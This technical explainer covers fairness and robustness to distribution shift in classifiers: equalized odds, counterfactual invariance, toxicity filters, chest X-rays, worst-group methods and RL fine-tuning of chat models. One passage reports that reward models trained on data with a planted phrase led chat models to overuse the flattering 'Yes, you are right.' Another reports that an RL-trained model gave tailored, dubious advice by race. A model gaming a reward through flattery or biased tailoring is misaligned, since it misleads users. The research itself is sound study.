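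### A filter that moves to another site

Model A, the filter from the earlier comparison of groups, correctly classifies 95% of toxic comments and 60% of harmless ones when they name an identity group. When they don't name the group, it correctly classifies 80% of toxic comments and 95% of harmless ones. On its original site, 13% of comments are toxic, about 7% of the harmless ones name the group, and model A's accuracy is 91.6%.

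Suppose a company installs model A on a forum where people often discuss their identities. The toxic share is still 13%, and toxic comments name the group as often as before, but half of the harmless comments now name it. Out of 10,000 comments, model A gets this many right:

$$380 + 720 + 0.60 \times 4{,}350 + 0.95 \times 4{,}350 \approx 7{,}842$$

Its accuracy has fallen to 78.4%, although it treats each type of comment exactly as it did before.

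Another filter, model D, has a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 8% whether or not a comment names the group. Its accuracy on the original site is 0.13 × 0.85 + 0.87 × 0.92, or 91.1%, slightly below model A's. On the forum it is still 91.1%. Model D becomes more accurate than model A once more than about 8.4% of harmless comments name the group, which is only slightly above the original site's 7%.

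Model D satisfies equalized odds and model A doesn't. Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* that this explains the difference. They call a model *risk invariant* if its expected loss is the same across a stated family of data sets. In their family, the share of each label and the distribution of inputs within each combination of label and attribute stay fixed. Only the frequency of the attribute within each label can change, as it did on the forum. They prove in Proposition 1 that equalized odds implies risk invariance across this family. The proof has four steps.

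1. Let $R_{zy}$ be the model's average loss on inputs with attribute $z$ and label $y$. Its overall loss is a weighted average of the four cells:

$$R = \sum_{y} P(Y=y)\big[P(Z=0 \mid Y=y)\,R_{0y} + P(Z=1 \mid Y=y)\,R_{1y}\big]$$

2. Moving to another data set in the family changes only the two weights inside the brackets. The four losses stay the same because the inputs within each cell, and the model, stay the same.
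3. Under equalized odds, the predictions for a given label have the same distribution in both groups. The losses therefore do too, so $R_{0y} = R_{1y}$.
4. The two weights in the brackets add up to 1. If the losses they multiply are equal, changing the weights changes nothing.

For yes-or-no decisions, with the error rate as the loss, risk invariance also implies equalized odds, so the two requirements are equivalent. If the two groups have different error rates for some label, changing the mix of groups within that label changes the overall error rate. For models that output scores, risk invariance is weaker than equalized odds because it requires only the average losses to match.

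### Two directions of causation

The proof assumes that only the mix of groups changes, and a *causal graph* can provide a reason to believe this. In this diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Two variables with no arrow between them may still be correlated because they share a cause, and holding that cause fixed removes the correlation. Holding a shared *effect* fixed creates a correlation between its causes. For example, rain and a garden sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

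Causation can run in either direction between text and label. A film's star rating reflects an opinion the reviewer held before writing the review, while readers vote on whether the review is helpful after reading it.

Veitch and colleagues ask what each direction implies for a *counterfactually invariant* predictor. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if the unwanted attribute had the value $z$ and nothing independent of the attribute had changed. The predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

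$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values. When the attribute is protected, this is counterfactual fairness. Nobody sees both versions of a real comment, so Veitch and colleagues work out what invariance implies for data that people can collect. Their Theorem 3.2 has three cases:

- If the label produces the text, the predictor satisfies equalized odds.
- If the text produces the label, and the label and the attribute may share a cause but selection plays no part, the predictor satisfies demographic parity.
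- If the text produces the label, selection rather than a shared cause links the label to the attribute, and the association is purely spurious, the predictor satisfies equalized odds.

In all three cases, an invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect, so its predictions differ between groups only if that part also differs.

For example, a model might predict a reviewer's rating from the text of a film review, with genre as the unwanted attribute. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously, words of praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies. Praise is connected to genre only through the rating, so the connection disappears among reviews with the same rating. A predictor that uses only the praise therefore satisfies equalized odds.

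Now suppose a model predicts how many helpful votes a review gets, and the reviewer's sentiment is the unwanted attribute. Sentiment and votes are correlated because books attract both more praise and more votes. Suppose also that the amount of detail in a review depends on neither sentiment nor product. A predictor that uses only detail will then satisfy demographic parity, making the same predictions, on average, for positive and negative reviews. But it will violate equalized odds. Among reviews with many votes, those of other products tend to be more detailed and less positive than those of books, so detail and sentiment become correlated once votes are held fixed (the sprinkler effect). Training the predictor to satisfy equalized odds would push it away from invariance.

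Selection also connects group and text through the label. If a data set leaves out certain combinations of label and attribute, the remaining texts will differ between groups overall, but not between groups with the same label.

### The most accurate robust model

A model can be risk invariant and still be useless. For example, a filter that flags nothing is right 87% of the time on both sites. Makar and D'Amour's Proposition 2 therefore concerns the most accurate risk-invariant model.

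They assume that the input contains a part, $X^*$, that carries all of the label's influence and that the attribute doesn't affect. In a comment, this might be the insults and threats but not the group's name. The best risk-invariant predictor is then $E[Y \mid X^*]$, the probability of the label given that part alone. In ideal data, where the label and the attribute are unrelated, the group's name doesn't help predict the label, so no model can beat this predictor. Any other risk-invariant model has the same loss across the whole family of distributions as it has on the ideal data, so it can't beat this predictor on any of them. This predictor also satisfies equalized odds, because $X^*$ is independent of the attribute once the label is fixed.

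Requiring equalized odds therefore doesn't conflict with getting the best performance that holds up under these shifts. It still lowers performance on the original data, where the shortcut helps and model A beats model D by half a percentage point. How much that matters depends on how long the company expects its comments to keep resembling that data.

Proposition 3 is that the same predictor violates demographic parity whenever the label and the attribute are correlated, provided its predictions respond to the label at all. On the original site, for example, Model D flags 38.8% of comments that name the group and 15.7% of the others, because 40% of those that name it are toxic and 10% of the others are. On the forum, the same filter flags 14.5% of comments that name the group and 21.2% of the others, so the gap reverses. A developer could make the two rates match on the original site only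 by making the filter less sensitive to toxicity or dependent on the group's name, and the rates would still differ on the forum.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The label and the attribute both help to produce the input, and neither causes the other.
- The model can recover $X^*$ from the input.
- Only the frequency of the attribute within each label changes between data sets.
- The training data contain every combination of label and attribute that the model will meet in use.
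- The recorded labels are correct.

Proposition 1 needs only the third assumption, and its arithmetic does not involve causes. The other assumptions matter for training a good model or for relying on its errors being real errors.

Veitch and colleagues prove a similar result about counterfactual invariance. Under suitable conditions, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on any data set with the same causal structure and the same share of each label. A predictor that is not invariant may still do better, because invariance excludes every part of the text that the attribute affects, even parts that are useful everywhere, such as some uses of "gay" as an insult. Their proof that the invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance covers only purely spurious associations.

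The conclusion changes more drastically when the attribute causes the label, because robustness then requires the model to use the attribute, which counterfactual invariance forbids. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which affects both the risk of a thickened heart muscle and the electrical recording that doctors use to diagnose it. A heavier population will have more disease, so the share of each label changes with the population. The paper shows that a predictor using both the recording and the patient's body mass index stays valid when the population changes, while one using only the recording generally doesn't. In one simulation, a model without the attribute did worse than random guessing after a large shift, and a method designed to produce invariant models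 wasn't reliably robust either.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the protected attribute. The task fits their assumptions fairly well because pneumonia and sex both affect the image, and the two don't interact much.

They took 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public collection, keeping only patients who definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. They left many healthy women out of the training data, so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Anyone who could tell a patient's sex from an image could therefore guess the diagnosis quite well. Across six test sets, they varied both percentages together from 10% to 95% and kept the share of pneumonia cases fixed.

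They trained the same neural network in four ways. One version had no fairness penalty. The other three added a penalty on the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two distributions, here those of the network's internal representations of men and of women:

- One penalised any overall difference between the sexes, which encourages demographic parity.
- One penalised differences among patients with the same diagnosis, which encourages equalized odds directly.
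- One first gave each patient the weight $P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z)$, which imitates data where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, and then penalised any overall difference.

With the weights, each man with pneumonia counted about 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia about 0.4 times.

The network without a penalty did best on data like its training data but got worse quickly as the correlation between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. The weighted version did worse on data like the training data but better on the test sets least like it. It also had smaller violations of equalized odds and more stable losses than the other versions, as Propositions 1 and 2 would suggest. The demographic-parity version came closer to demographic parity than the weighted version but was less robust. It had learned to use sex in the opposite direction to cancel out the difference in pneumonia rates.

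More surprisingly, the direct penalty for equalized odds worked less well than the weighted one. The network learned from batches of 64 images, and an average batch would contain only about two men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable comparison with the women. Makar and D'Amour did find that the penalty's estimates were unstable. So even when the theory identifies the right requirement, it may not show the best way to train for it.

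This single experiment used images and a correlation the researchers created. It shows that the theory can work when its assumptions roughly hold. They may not hold for language, because a group's name can change the meaning of the words around it, whereas a patient's sex rarely changes how pneumonia looks.

### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues used the language model BERT to test their theorem on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one task BERT predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, so the text came before the label. In the other it predicted whether the product carried the tag "Clothing", so the label came first. The unwanted attribute was the reviewer's sentiment, which matched the label in 30% of training examples and in different proportions of the test examples.

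Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the match increased, and at 80% the helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models did best with the penalty that fit the direction of causation, which was demographic parity for helpfulness and equalized odds for the clothing tag. Applying the demographic-parity penalty to the clothing task made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On MNLI, where annotators were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, the equalized-odds penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the demographic-parity penalty did not.

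Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both penalties to reward models and then used those models to train chat models. In one experiment they added "Yes, you are right." to the better of two answers 80% of the time and to the worse one otherwise. With an ordinary reward model, the chat model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled replies on 93% of test prompts. The penalty within each label reduced this to 20%, and the overall penalty only to 63%. In another experiment, on human preferences in conversations that mentioned demographic groups, the overall penalty cut an average measure of discrimination from 0.121 to 0.058, while the penalty within each label cut it only to 0.084.

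Wang and colleagues give a different reason for trying both penalties, but the results are what we would expect from Veitch and colleagues' theorem. In the first experiment, the researchers knew which answer was better before they added the phrase, so the label produced the text. In the second, people read the finished answers before choosing between them. The discrimination result is less secure because the average includes some reversals. When only names hinted at gender, the penalty within each label gave a worse score than no penalty.

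A chat model's replies usually have no correct label, so equalized odds isn't defined for them. Demir and colleagues instead require a model's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone to have roughly the same distribution for two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant demographic detail. Since nobody can measure all of these directly, they compare the average reward of the two sets of replies. They found it safer to score both sets under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words, because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common scale.

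### From group measures back to individuals

Under Theorem 3.2, a counterfactually invariant filter must satisfy the matching group measure, but a filter can satisfy the measure without being invariant. For example, a filter could flag half of all comments only if they name gay people and the other half only if they name straight people. It would flag 50% of comments about each group and so satisfy demographic parity, yet swapping the group would reverse every decision. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions of this sort limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if the group were swapped.

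They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. If the attribute affects everything, the predictor has to give every input the same answer. Language may be an exception, which "almost all" in its mathematical sense allows. Dialect affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary at once, but two dialects can express the same meaning. A filter that recovered the meaning and responded only to that would be invariant and still useful.

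Anthis and Veitch reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that no causal effects happen to cancel each other out exactly. Counterfactual fairness is then *equivalent* to a group measure in each of three situations:

- *Measurement error.* The attribute affects which label people record but not the truth. Police might detect more of one group's crimes, for example. The equivalent measure is demographic parity.
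- *Selection on the label.* The label and the attribute both affect who enters the data, as when sicker and richer patients have more laboratory tests. The equivalent measure is equalized odds.
- *Selection on the predictors.* The inputs and the attribute affect who enters the data, as when a bank has records only for people who chose to become its customers. The equivalent measure is calibration, which here requires only that a given prediction be equally reliable in both groups.

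They tested this on US census data after adding an artificial protected attribute and each of the three biases. The fair predictor came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching fairness measure every time. Under measurement error, for example, its demographic parity gap was 0.05 points, while its equalized odds gap was 9 points. The fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the data with measurement error (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate once the bias was removed (82.0% against 80.3%).

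The assumption that nothing cancels out excludes the filter that reverses every decision. This assumption is plausible for natural processes, where an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. But training a model to satisfy a group measure rewards it for such a cancellation, and the X-ray model trained for demographic parity learned one. A group measure is therefore better evidence of counterfactual fairness when the model wasn't trained to satisfy it. If it was, a swap test is a useful check.

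### What produces a toxicity label?

To apply this to the toxicity filter, a developer has to decide whether the label produces the comment or the reverse. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, suggest that whichever existed first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other from it. They note that labels for a writer's intent can go either way, because the label produces the text if writers state their intent before they write, but the text produces the label if other people read it and guess the intent.

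Annotators labelled the comments in CivilComments after reading them, so by this rule the text produces the label. However, the annotation may only be a proxy for what a developer cares about. If a site's policy targets people who mean to attack others, the label of interest is the writer's hostility, which came before the comment and which the annotators are trying to detect. In that case, under the theory, equalized odds is the appropriate criterion. If the policy concerns the effect on readers, as Jigsaw's definition of toxicity does, the comment comes before the label.

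On this second view, with writers' hostility as the shared cause, Theorem 3.2 seems to recommend demographic parity. That would be a strange standard for a comment filter, since even a perfect filter would miss parity by 30 percentage points in the example. The theorem assumes that the part of the text the attribute doesn't affect is also statistically unrelated to the attribute. This assumption fails for comments because a writer who singles out gay people because of hostility is also likely to write insults, so a filter that responded only to insults would still flag comments about gay people more often. Veitch and colleagues call this restriction the main limitation of their paper and warn that their method discards too much information when the assumption fails. The direction of causation alone therefore doesn't justify demographic parity here.

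It doesn't guarantee equalized odds either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined the best possible predictor in six situations without selection. It was guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds in only one, where the label produces the input, inputs with the same label look alike across groups, and the model doesn't receive group membership separately. Texts with the same label rarely look alike across groups, since names, vocabulary and dialect differ. Harmless comments about gay people, for example, may include more angry replies to abuse, which are harder to tell from abuse than a harmless comment about football. If annotators apply one standard to all comments, the best predictor satisfies calibration rather than equalized odds.

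Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing groups after reweighting the data so that the groups contain similar cases. For the toxicity filter, this could mean comparing equally angry comments that do and don't name the group. If the gap in false-positive rates disappears, the anger may explain the gap. The people whose comments the filter deletes are still harmed, but the remedy would be to make the filter classify angry comments more accurately rather than ignore the group's name.

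The recommendations for a comment filter, on the theory's own assumptions, are as follows.

| What the label records | Source of its correlation with the group | Measure that a counterfactually fair filter satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's intent | A shared cause or selection | Equalized odds |
| Readers' reactions | A shared cause | Demographic parity, if the rest of the text is unrelated to the group |
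| Readers' reactions | Selection by label, such as collecting comments that users reported | Equalized odds |
| Readers' reactions | Selection by text, such as a keyword search | Calibration |
| Readers' reactions, with errors that depend on the group | The errors | Demographic parity |

Real collections often combine several of these. For example, the smaller of the two tweet collections with a dialect bias may combine keyword selection with annotator error, in which case no single measure in the table would be enough.

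People can also disagree about the causal graph. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, shows that two people with different causal models can judge the same criterion satisfied to different degrees. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that researchers record the causal direction when they collect language data, which would at least settle what came first. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the structure from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals. Their method relies on a model being able to satisfy the right invariance and still predict well, while having to discard useful information to satisfy the wrong one. The method recovered the true structure in simulations and did well on image datasets. But it measures usefulness against the recorded labels, so biased labels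 could lead it to infer the wrong structure.

### When the label itself is biased

Suppose a site has 1,000 comments in African American English and 1,000 in Standard American English, and 100 in each set are toxic. Annotators label the Standard American English comments correctly, but they mislabel 180 of the 900 harmless African American English comments as toxic. The table compares a filter that agrees with the annotators on every comment with one that flags only the truly toxic comments.

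| Measure, using the recorded labels | Copies the annotators | Flags only truly toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, dialect / standard | 100% / 100% | 36% / 100% |
| False-positive rate, dialect / standard | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Share flagged, dialect / standard | 28% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

Equalized odds rates the filter that copies the annotators as perfectly fair and the correct filter as badly unfair. Demographic parity gives the right answer, as Anthis and Veitch's result for measurement error would predict, but only because the two sets are equally toxic in reality. If they weren't, the correct filter would also violate demographic parity, and a developer couldn't tell from the recorded labels how much of the gap between the sets came from the annotators.

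Robustness tests have the same weakness. By Proposition 1, the filter that copies the annotators keeps its perfect measured accuracy however the mix of dialects changes, as long as annotators on the new site make the same mistake. It also keeps deleting a fifth of the harmless comments in African American English. To discover this, the developer needs better labels, for instance from speakers of the dialect, who can recognise which flagged comments were harmless.

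## Whether removing shortcuts makes models fairer

Proofs about equalized odds and risk invariance show that, under certain assumptions, one model can be both fair and robust. But a developer who trains a model not to rely on a shortcut may not get one that is both. Researchers test this by applying a method built for robustness and measuring fairness, or by applying a fairness method and measuring robustness.

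### Early experiments on toxicity filters

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tried a robustness method called *invariant risk minimization* on CivilComments. The method keeps the training data in separate "environments", such as different forums, instead of pooling it. It then looks for features $\Phi$ of the text for which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every environment $e$:

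$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\hat{w}} R^e(\hat{w} \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If a group's name predicts toxicity more strongly on one forum than on another, the best weight for the name differs between the two forums, so the method should stop using the name.

The researchers built two training environments. In one, 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless comments mentioned a chosen group. In the other, the shares were 90% and 10%. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so that 10% of toxic comments and 90% of harmless ones mentioned the group. The equalized-odds gap below is the average of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

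| Group mentioned | Test accuracy, standard / invariant | Equalized-odds gap, standard / invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 points |
| Muslims | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 points |
| People with mental illnesses or learning disabilities | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 points |

Accuracy and fairness both improved for three groups, and neither changed much for the fourth. The results are still poor. Half of the test comments were toxic, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time and have no equalized-odds gap. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier that didn't use the shortcut could reach 80%. They also chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results.

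The invariant classifier seems to have replaced the demographic shortcut with another one, comment length. When the researchers represented each comment by the average of its word embeddings, which removes information about length, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%. With the sum of the embeddings, which grows with length, it reached 62%. A filter that relies on length is fairer than one that relies on the word "Muslim", but length is a bad reason to delete a comment, and the filter would probably do worse on a site that limits comment length.

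Robustness can also mean that small changes of wording don't alter the prediction. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to give the same answer when any words in a text are replaced with similar ones. On a large set of online comments from Jigsaw, they measured unfairness by adding up how far each gender and sexual-orientation group's true- and false-positive rates were from the overall rates. One of their methods calculates an upper limit on the loss over all permitted replacements and trains the classifier to lower that limit. This method reduced the unfairness measure from 0.508 to 0.184, while three methods designed for fairness left it between 0.491 and 0.525.

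Why the robustness method did so much better is unclear. The permitted replacements didn't include "boy" for "girl", and adding gendered pairs such as "he" and "she" raised the unfairness to 0.237. The classifier also became worse at its main task, with its AUC falling from 0.957 to 0.913. This doubled the share of toxic and harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order, from 4.3% to 8.7%. Pruksachatkun and colleagues mainly report the gaps between groups rather than each group's error rates, so some of the improvement may come from worse performance on some groups rather than better performance on others. The results for BERT are more encouraging, as randomly replacing words during training lowered the unfairness from 0.553 to 0.286 while the AUC rose slightly.

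The reverse test gave mixed results. Pruksachatkun and colleagues measured the share of texts that a classifier provably gets right under every permitted replacement. For the comments, this share was 27% with ordinary training, 21% when they reweighted examples for fairness, and 64% when they trained the classifier against an adversary that tried to detect the group. For biographies, removing gender from the word embeddings to improve fairness lowered the share from 11.5% to 7.0%. Combining methods could also make a classifier less fair. Using these embeddings in the robust comment classifier raised its unfairness from 0.184 to 0.459, so a developer can't assume that two methods that help separately will also help together.

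In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) improved robustness and fairness by putting a heavier penalty on features that people had marked as spurious. But they measured robustness on film and book reviews, and fairness on a table of law-school applicants, so the experiment can't show whether a text classifier that becomes more robust also becomes fairer.

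### Training for the worst group

Many later methods concentrate on the groups a model serves badly. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Each group $g$ contains $n_g$ examples with the same label and the same attribute value, such as harmless comments that mention gay people. During training, group DRO increases the weights of groups with high losses, so that they count for more in the next update. This helps only while the groups' losses differ, so Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with strong limits on how closely the model could fit its training data.

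*Last-layer reweighting*, also called deep feature reweighting, needs less computation. A developer trains the model as usual, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the frozen layers already compute useful features and that the only problem is that the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. In the earlier toy model, the score was $h_1 + 0.3h_2$, where $h_1$ measures how insulting a comment is and $h_2$ records the dialect. Retraining on data in which dialect doesn't predict the label should push the 0.3 towards zero. The model would still encode the dialect but no longer use it.

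Both methods normally require people to record which groups each text mentions, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to avoid this step. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads unlabelled comments and proposes surface patterns, such as "mentions a religion". It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. On CivilComments this produced 1,695 candidates.
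2. After removing duplicates and faulty programs, UNMASK tests whether each pattern predicts a label, first on one part of the data and then on another. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong, as in harmless comments that mention a religion.
4. It tests whether the classifier relies on each pattern by editing the pattern out of sample comments, as in the MNLI experiment. The pattern's program confirms that the edit worked, and a second language model checks that the meaning has survived.
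5. The programs for the patterns that pass sort the training comments into groups for reweighting.

The six patterns with identity terms covered every identity in WILDS except men and women. Removing one of them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points on average. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's own effect, since an edit often removed several patterns at once.

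The pattern with the largest effect, at 67 points, was the use of words like "idiot" and "stupid". These words are often what makes a comment abusive, so it is odd to call them spurious.

Reweighting with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with last-layer reweighting and hand-labelled groups. A developer can therefore get about the same improvement without demographic labels.

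### Who gains when worst-group accuracy rises

The ordinary BERT classifier's worst group was *toxic* comments that mention Christians, so its worst-group accuracy reflected missed abuse rather than wrongful flags. A filter can often raise such a score by flagging more comments. Suppose a filter catches 59% of toxic comments about Christians, its worst group, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about gay people. A stricter version catches 72% of those toxic comments but wrongly flags 12% of the harmless ones. If accuracy on every other group is above 72%, worst-group accuracy rises by 13 points, but the filter now removes more than twice as many harmless comments about gay people.

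Something like this may have happened with UNMASK. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0% after reweighting. Most of the comments are harmless, so the most likely reason is that the filter wrongly flagged more of them. Ravuru and Srivastava's main results don't include false-positive rates for each group, equalized odds or demographic parity, so they don't show whether the reweighted filter treats harmless comments about minorities any better.

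Another debiasing method, *product of experts*, first trains a small model that sees only the suspicious patterns. It then combines that model's predictions with the main classifier's during training, so that the main classifier mostly learns what the patterns can't explain. Ravuru and Srivastava used this method to compare UNMASK's patterns with patterns from three simpler searches. With UNMASK's patterns, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. If used for moderation, it would wrongly remove fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse of the same groups.

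One of the simpler searches found ten insults and no identity terms. With the product-of-experts method, worst-group accuracy was 69.3% using its patterns and 66.0% using UNMASK's. A developer who chose by worst-group accuracy would therefore have chosen the filter whose training had not targeted the demographic shortcut.

### When balancing the data fails

Last-layer reweighting relies on balanced data, but balancing doesn't always remove a shortcut. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) studied data sets whose causal graphs they knew because they had constructed much of the data themselves. They balanced each data set so that the label and the unwanted attribute were unrelated, which was also the aim of the weighting in the chest X-ray experiment.

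In the image tasks, a model had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the unwanted cue was coloured noise at the top of the image. In the review task, it had to predict whether readers found a product review helpful, and the unwanted cue was a change to the spelling of common words. The researchers tested every model on data in which the label and the unwanted cue were unrelated.

| Task and training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
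|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
| Reviews, balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second unwanted cue, balanced for the first | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
| Digits whose noise colour depends on both label and attribute, balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

Balancing the data worked well on the simple digit task, where the label helps produce the image. In the review task, where the text comes before the label, balancing nearly closed the equalized-odds gap but left worst-group accuracy below a coin flip's. For this kind of task, Schrouff and colleagues recommend a penalty that encourages demographic parity, without balancing first.

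The researchers had balanced the data for only one unwanted cue, so a second one caused problems. A comment filter could fail in the same way if its developer balanced the data for group names but left a dialect correlated with the toxic label.

The last task shows why balancing can fail completely. The noise had one colour if both the label and the attribute were 0, and another otherwise. Making the label and the attribute unrelated doesn't help, because the colour still partly predicts the label. A model that relied on the colour would get every image with label 0 and attribute 1 wrong, which would explain the worst-group accuracy of zero. Language has similar cues. Whether "gay" is an insult depends on the rest of the comment, so balancing how often the word appears with each label won't teach a filter to tell the uses apart. According to Schrouff and colleagues, an equalized-odds penalty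 can succeed in the digit version of this problem, even though balancing fails there.

These tasks are small and artificial, so the exact figures don't matter much. But the results show that balanced data don't guarantee that a model is fair, or that it is accurate for every group.

### Removing the attribute altogether

A more direct approach, *fair representation learning*, trains a model so that its internal representation of an input contains no information about the protected attribute. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this can't improve predictions if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

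They divide the input into $X_Z$, the features that the true condition produces, and $X_A$, the features that the protected attribute produces. (Here $Z$ stands for the true condition, not the protected attribute.) In a medical photograph, $X_Z$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data *unbiased* if $X_A$ adds nothing to the prediction once $X_Z$ is known:

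$$Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z$$

Data can violate this condition because the groups have different rates of disease, because the disease looks different in each group, or because doctors label the groups differently. The proof then has three steps:

1. Removing the attribute has an effect only if ordinary training would have encoded it. Ordinary training, in the ideal case, encodes only what helps to predict the label. The attribute must therefore help in the training data, which means the training data are biased.
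2. Removing the attribute does no harm only if it wouldn't have helped on the test data. The test data must therefore be unbiased.
3. The same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased. If the training and test distributions match, removing the attribute either does nothing or discards useful information.

This explains why several earlier comparisons found no consistent benefit from fair representations. It also indicates that such representations might help when the training data contain a bias that is absent from the data the model is used on. Jones and colleagues treat fairness in this case as a problem of distribution shift.

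The proof has limits that matter for text classifiers. It assumes ideal training with unlimited data, whereas real models pick up some cues that help only by chance. It also counts information as useful if it predicts the *recorded* label. When annotators penalise African American English, a filter that ignores the dialect predicts their mistaken labels less accurately, which most people would call an improvement.

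The proof is compatible with gains for some subgroups. In the earlier example of ambiguous biographies, a classifier that used pronouns missed every female surgeon. Removing the pronouns could help those surgeons while reducing accuracy for women overall. Worst-group accuracy can rise on unchanged data because female surgeons count as a separate group in that measure.

### Reinforcement learning can add the problem back

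In chat models, later training can also create demographic differences that an earlier version didn't have. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that didn't refer to people. This model treated versions of a prompt that differed only in demographics alike, but it wasn't very helpful. They then gave it 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the reward model Skywork, using pairs of prompts that were identical except for race or gender and deserved equivalent answers.

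The model became more helpful but less even-handed. Three language models scored its replies on whether the advice, the tone or the assumed ability of the person depended on the demographic detail, and whether the reply commented on that detail unprompted. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the lowest scores on all four points and the largest demographic difference in the DiscrimEval decisions.

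The cause seems to be that Skywork gives slightly more reward to replies tailored to the group in the prompt. The extra reward was about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, less than the constant bonus of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. But the constant bonus cancels in training, while the extra reward for tailored replies affects every comparison and can build up over many updates.

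This appears to conflict with Eloundou and colleagues' finding that stereotyping in ChatGPT was much lower after reinforcement learning. But Demir and colleagues started with a model they had deliberately made even-handed, so there was little bias to remove. They also counted differences in advice and tone that are not harmful stereotypes.

Their best remedy was *reward matching*. Suppose $x$ is a prompt about a woman and $x'$ is the same prompt about a man, with replies $y$ and $y'$. A function $\tau$ swaps the gendered words in a reply and leaves the rest alone. If $r$ is the reward, the method adds a correction to the training signal that reduces

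$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

The first term compares the average score of the woman's own replies with the average score the man's replies would get if they were rewritten to be about her. If the woman's replies average 10 points under her prompt and the man's rewritten replies average 9, the first term is ½. Training then brings the two averages closer together.

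Reward matching gave the highest judge scores and made the model about as helpful as ordinary reinforcement learning did. But it only slowed the growth of demographic differences, and no method that Demir and colleagues tried restored the model's original even-handedness. The judges' individual ratings were noisy, so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

A simpler remedy trained the model to give similar next-word probabilities for both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on full replies. The tests typically need only one word, whereas a small difference early in a long reply can lead to a different answer. One model trained this way told a white user that race has no bearing on saving money, but told a Black user to look for Black-led financial institutions and added several dubious statistics about Black savers.

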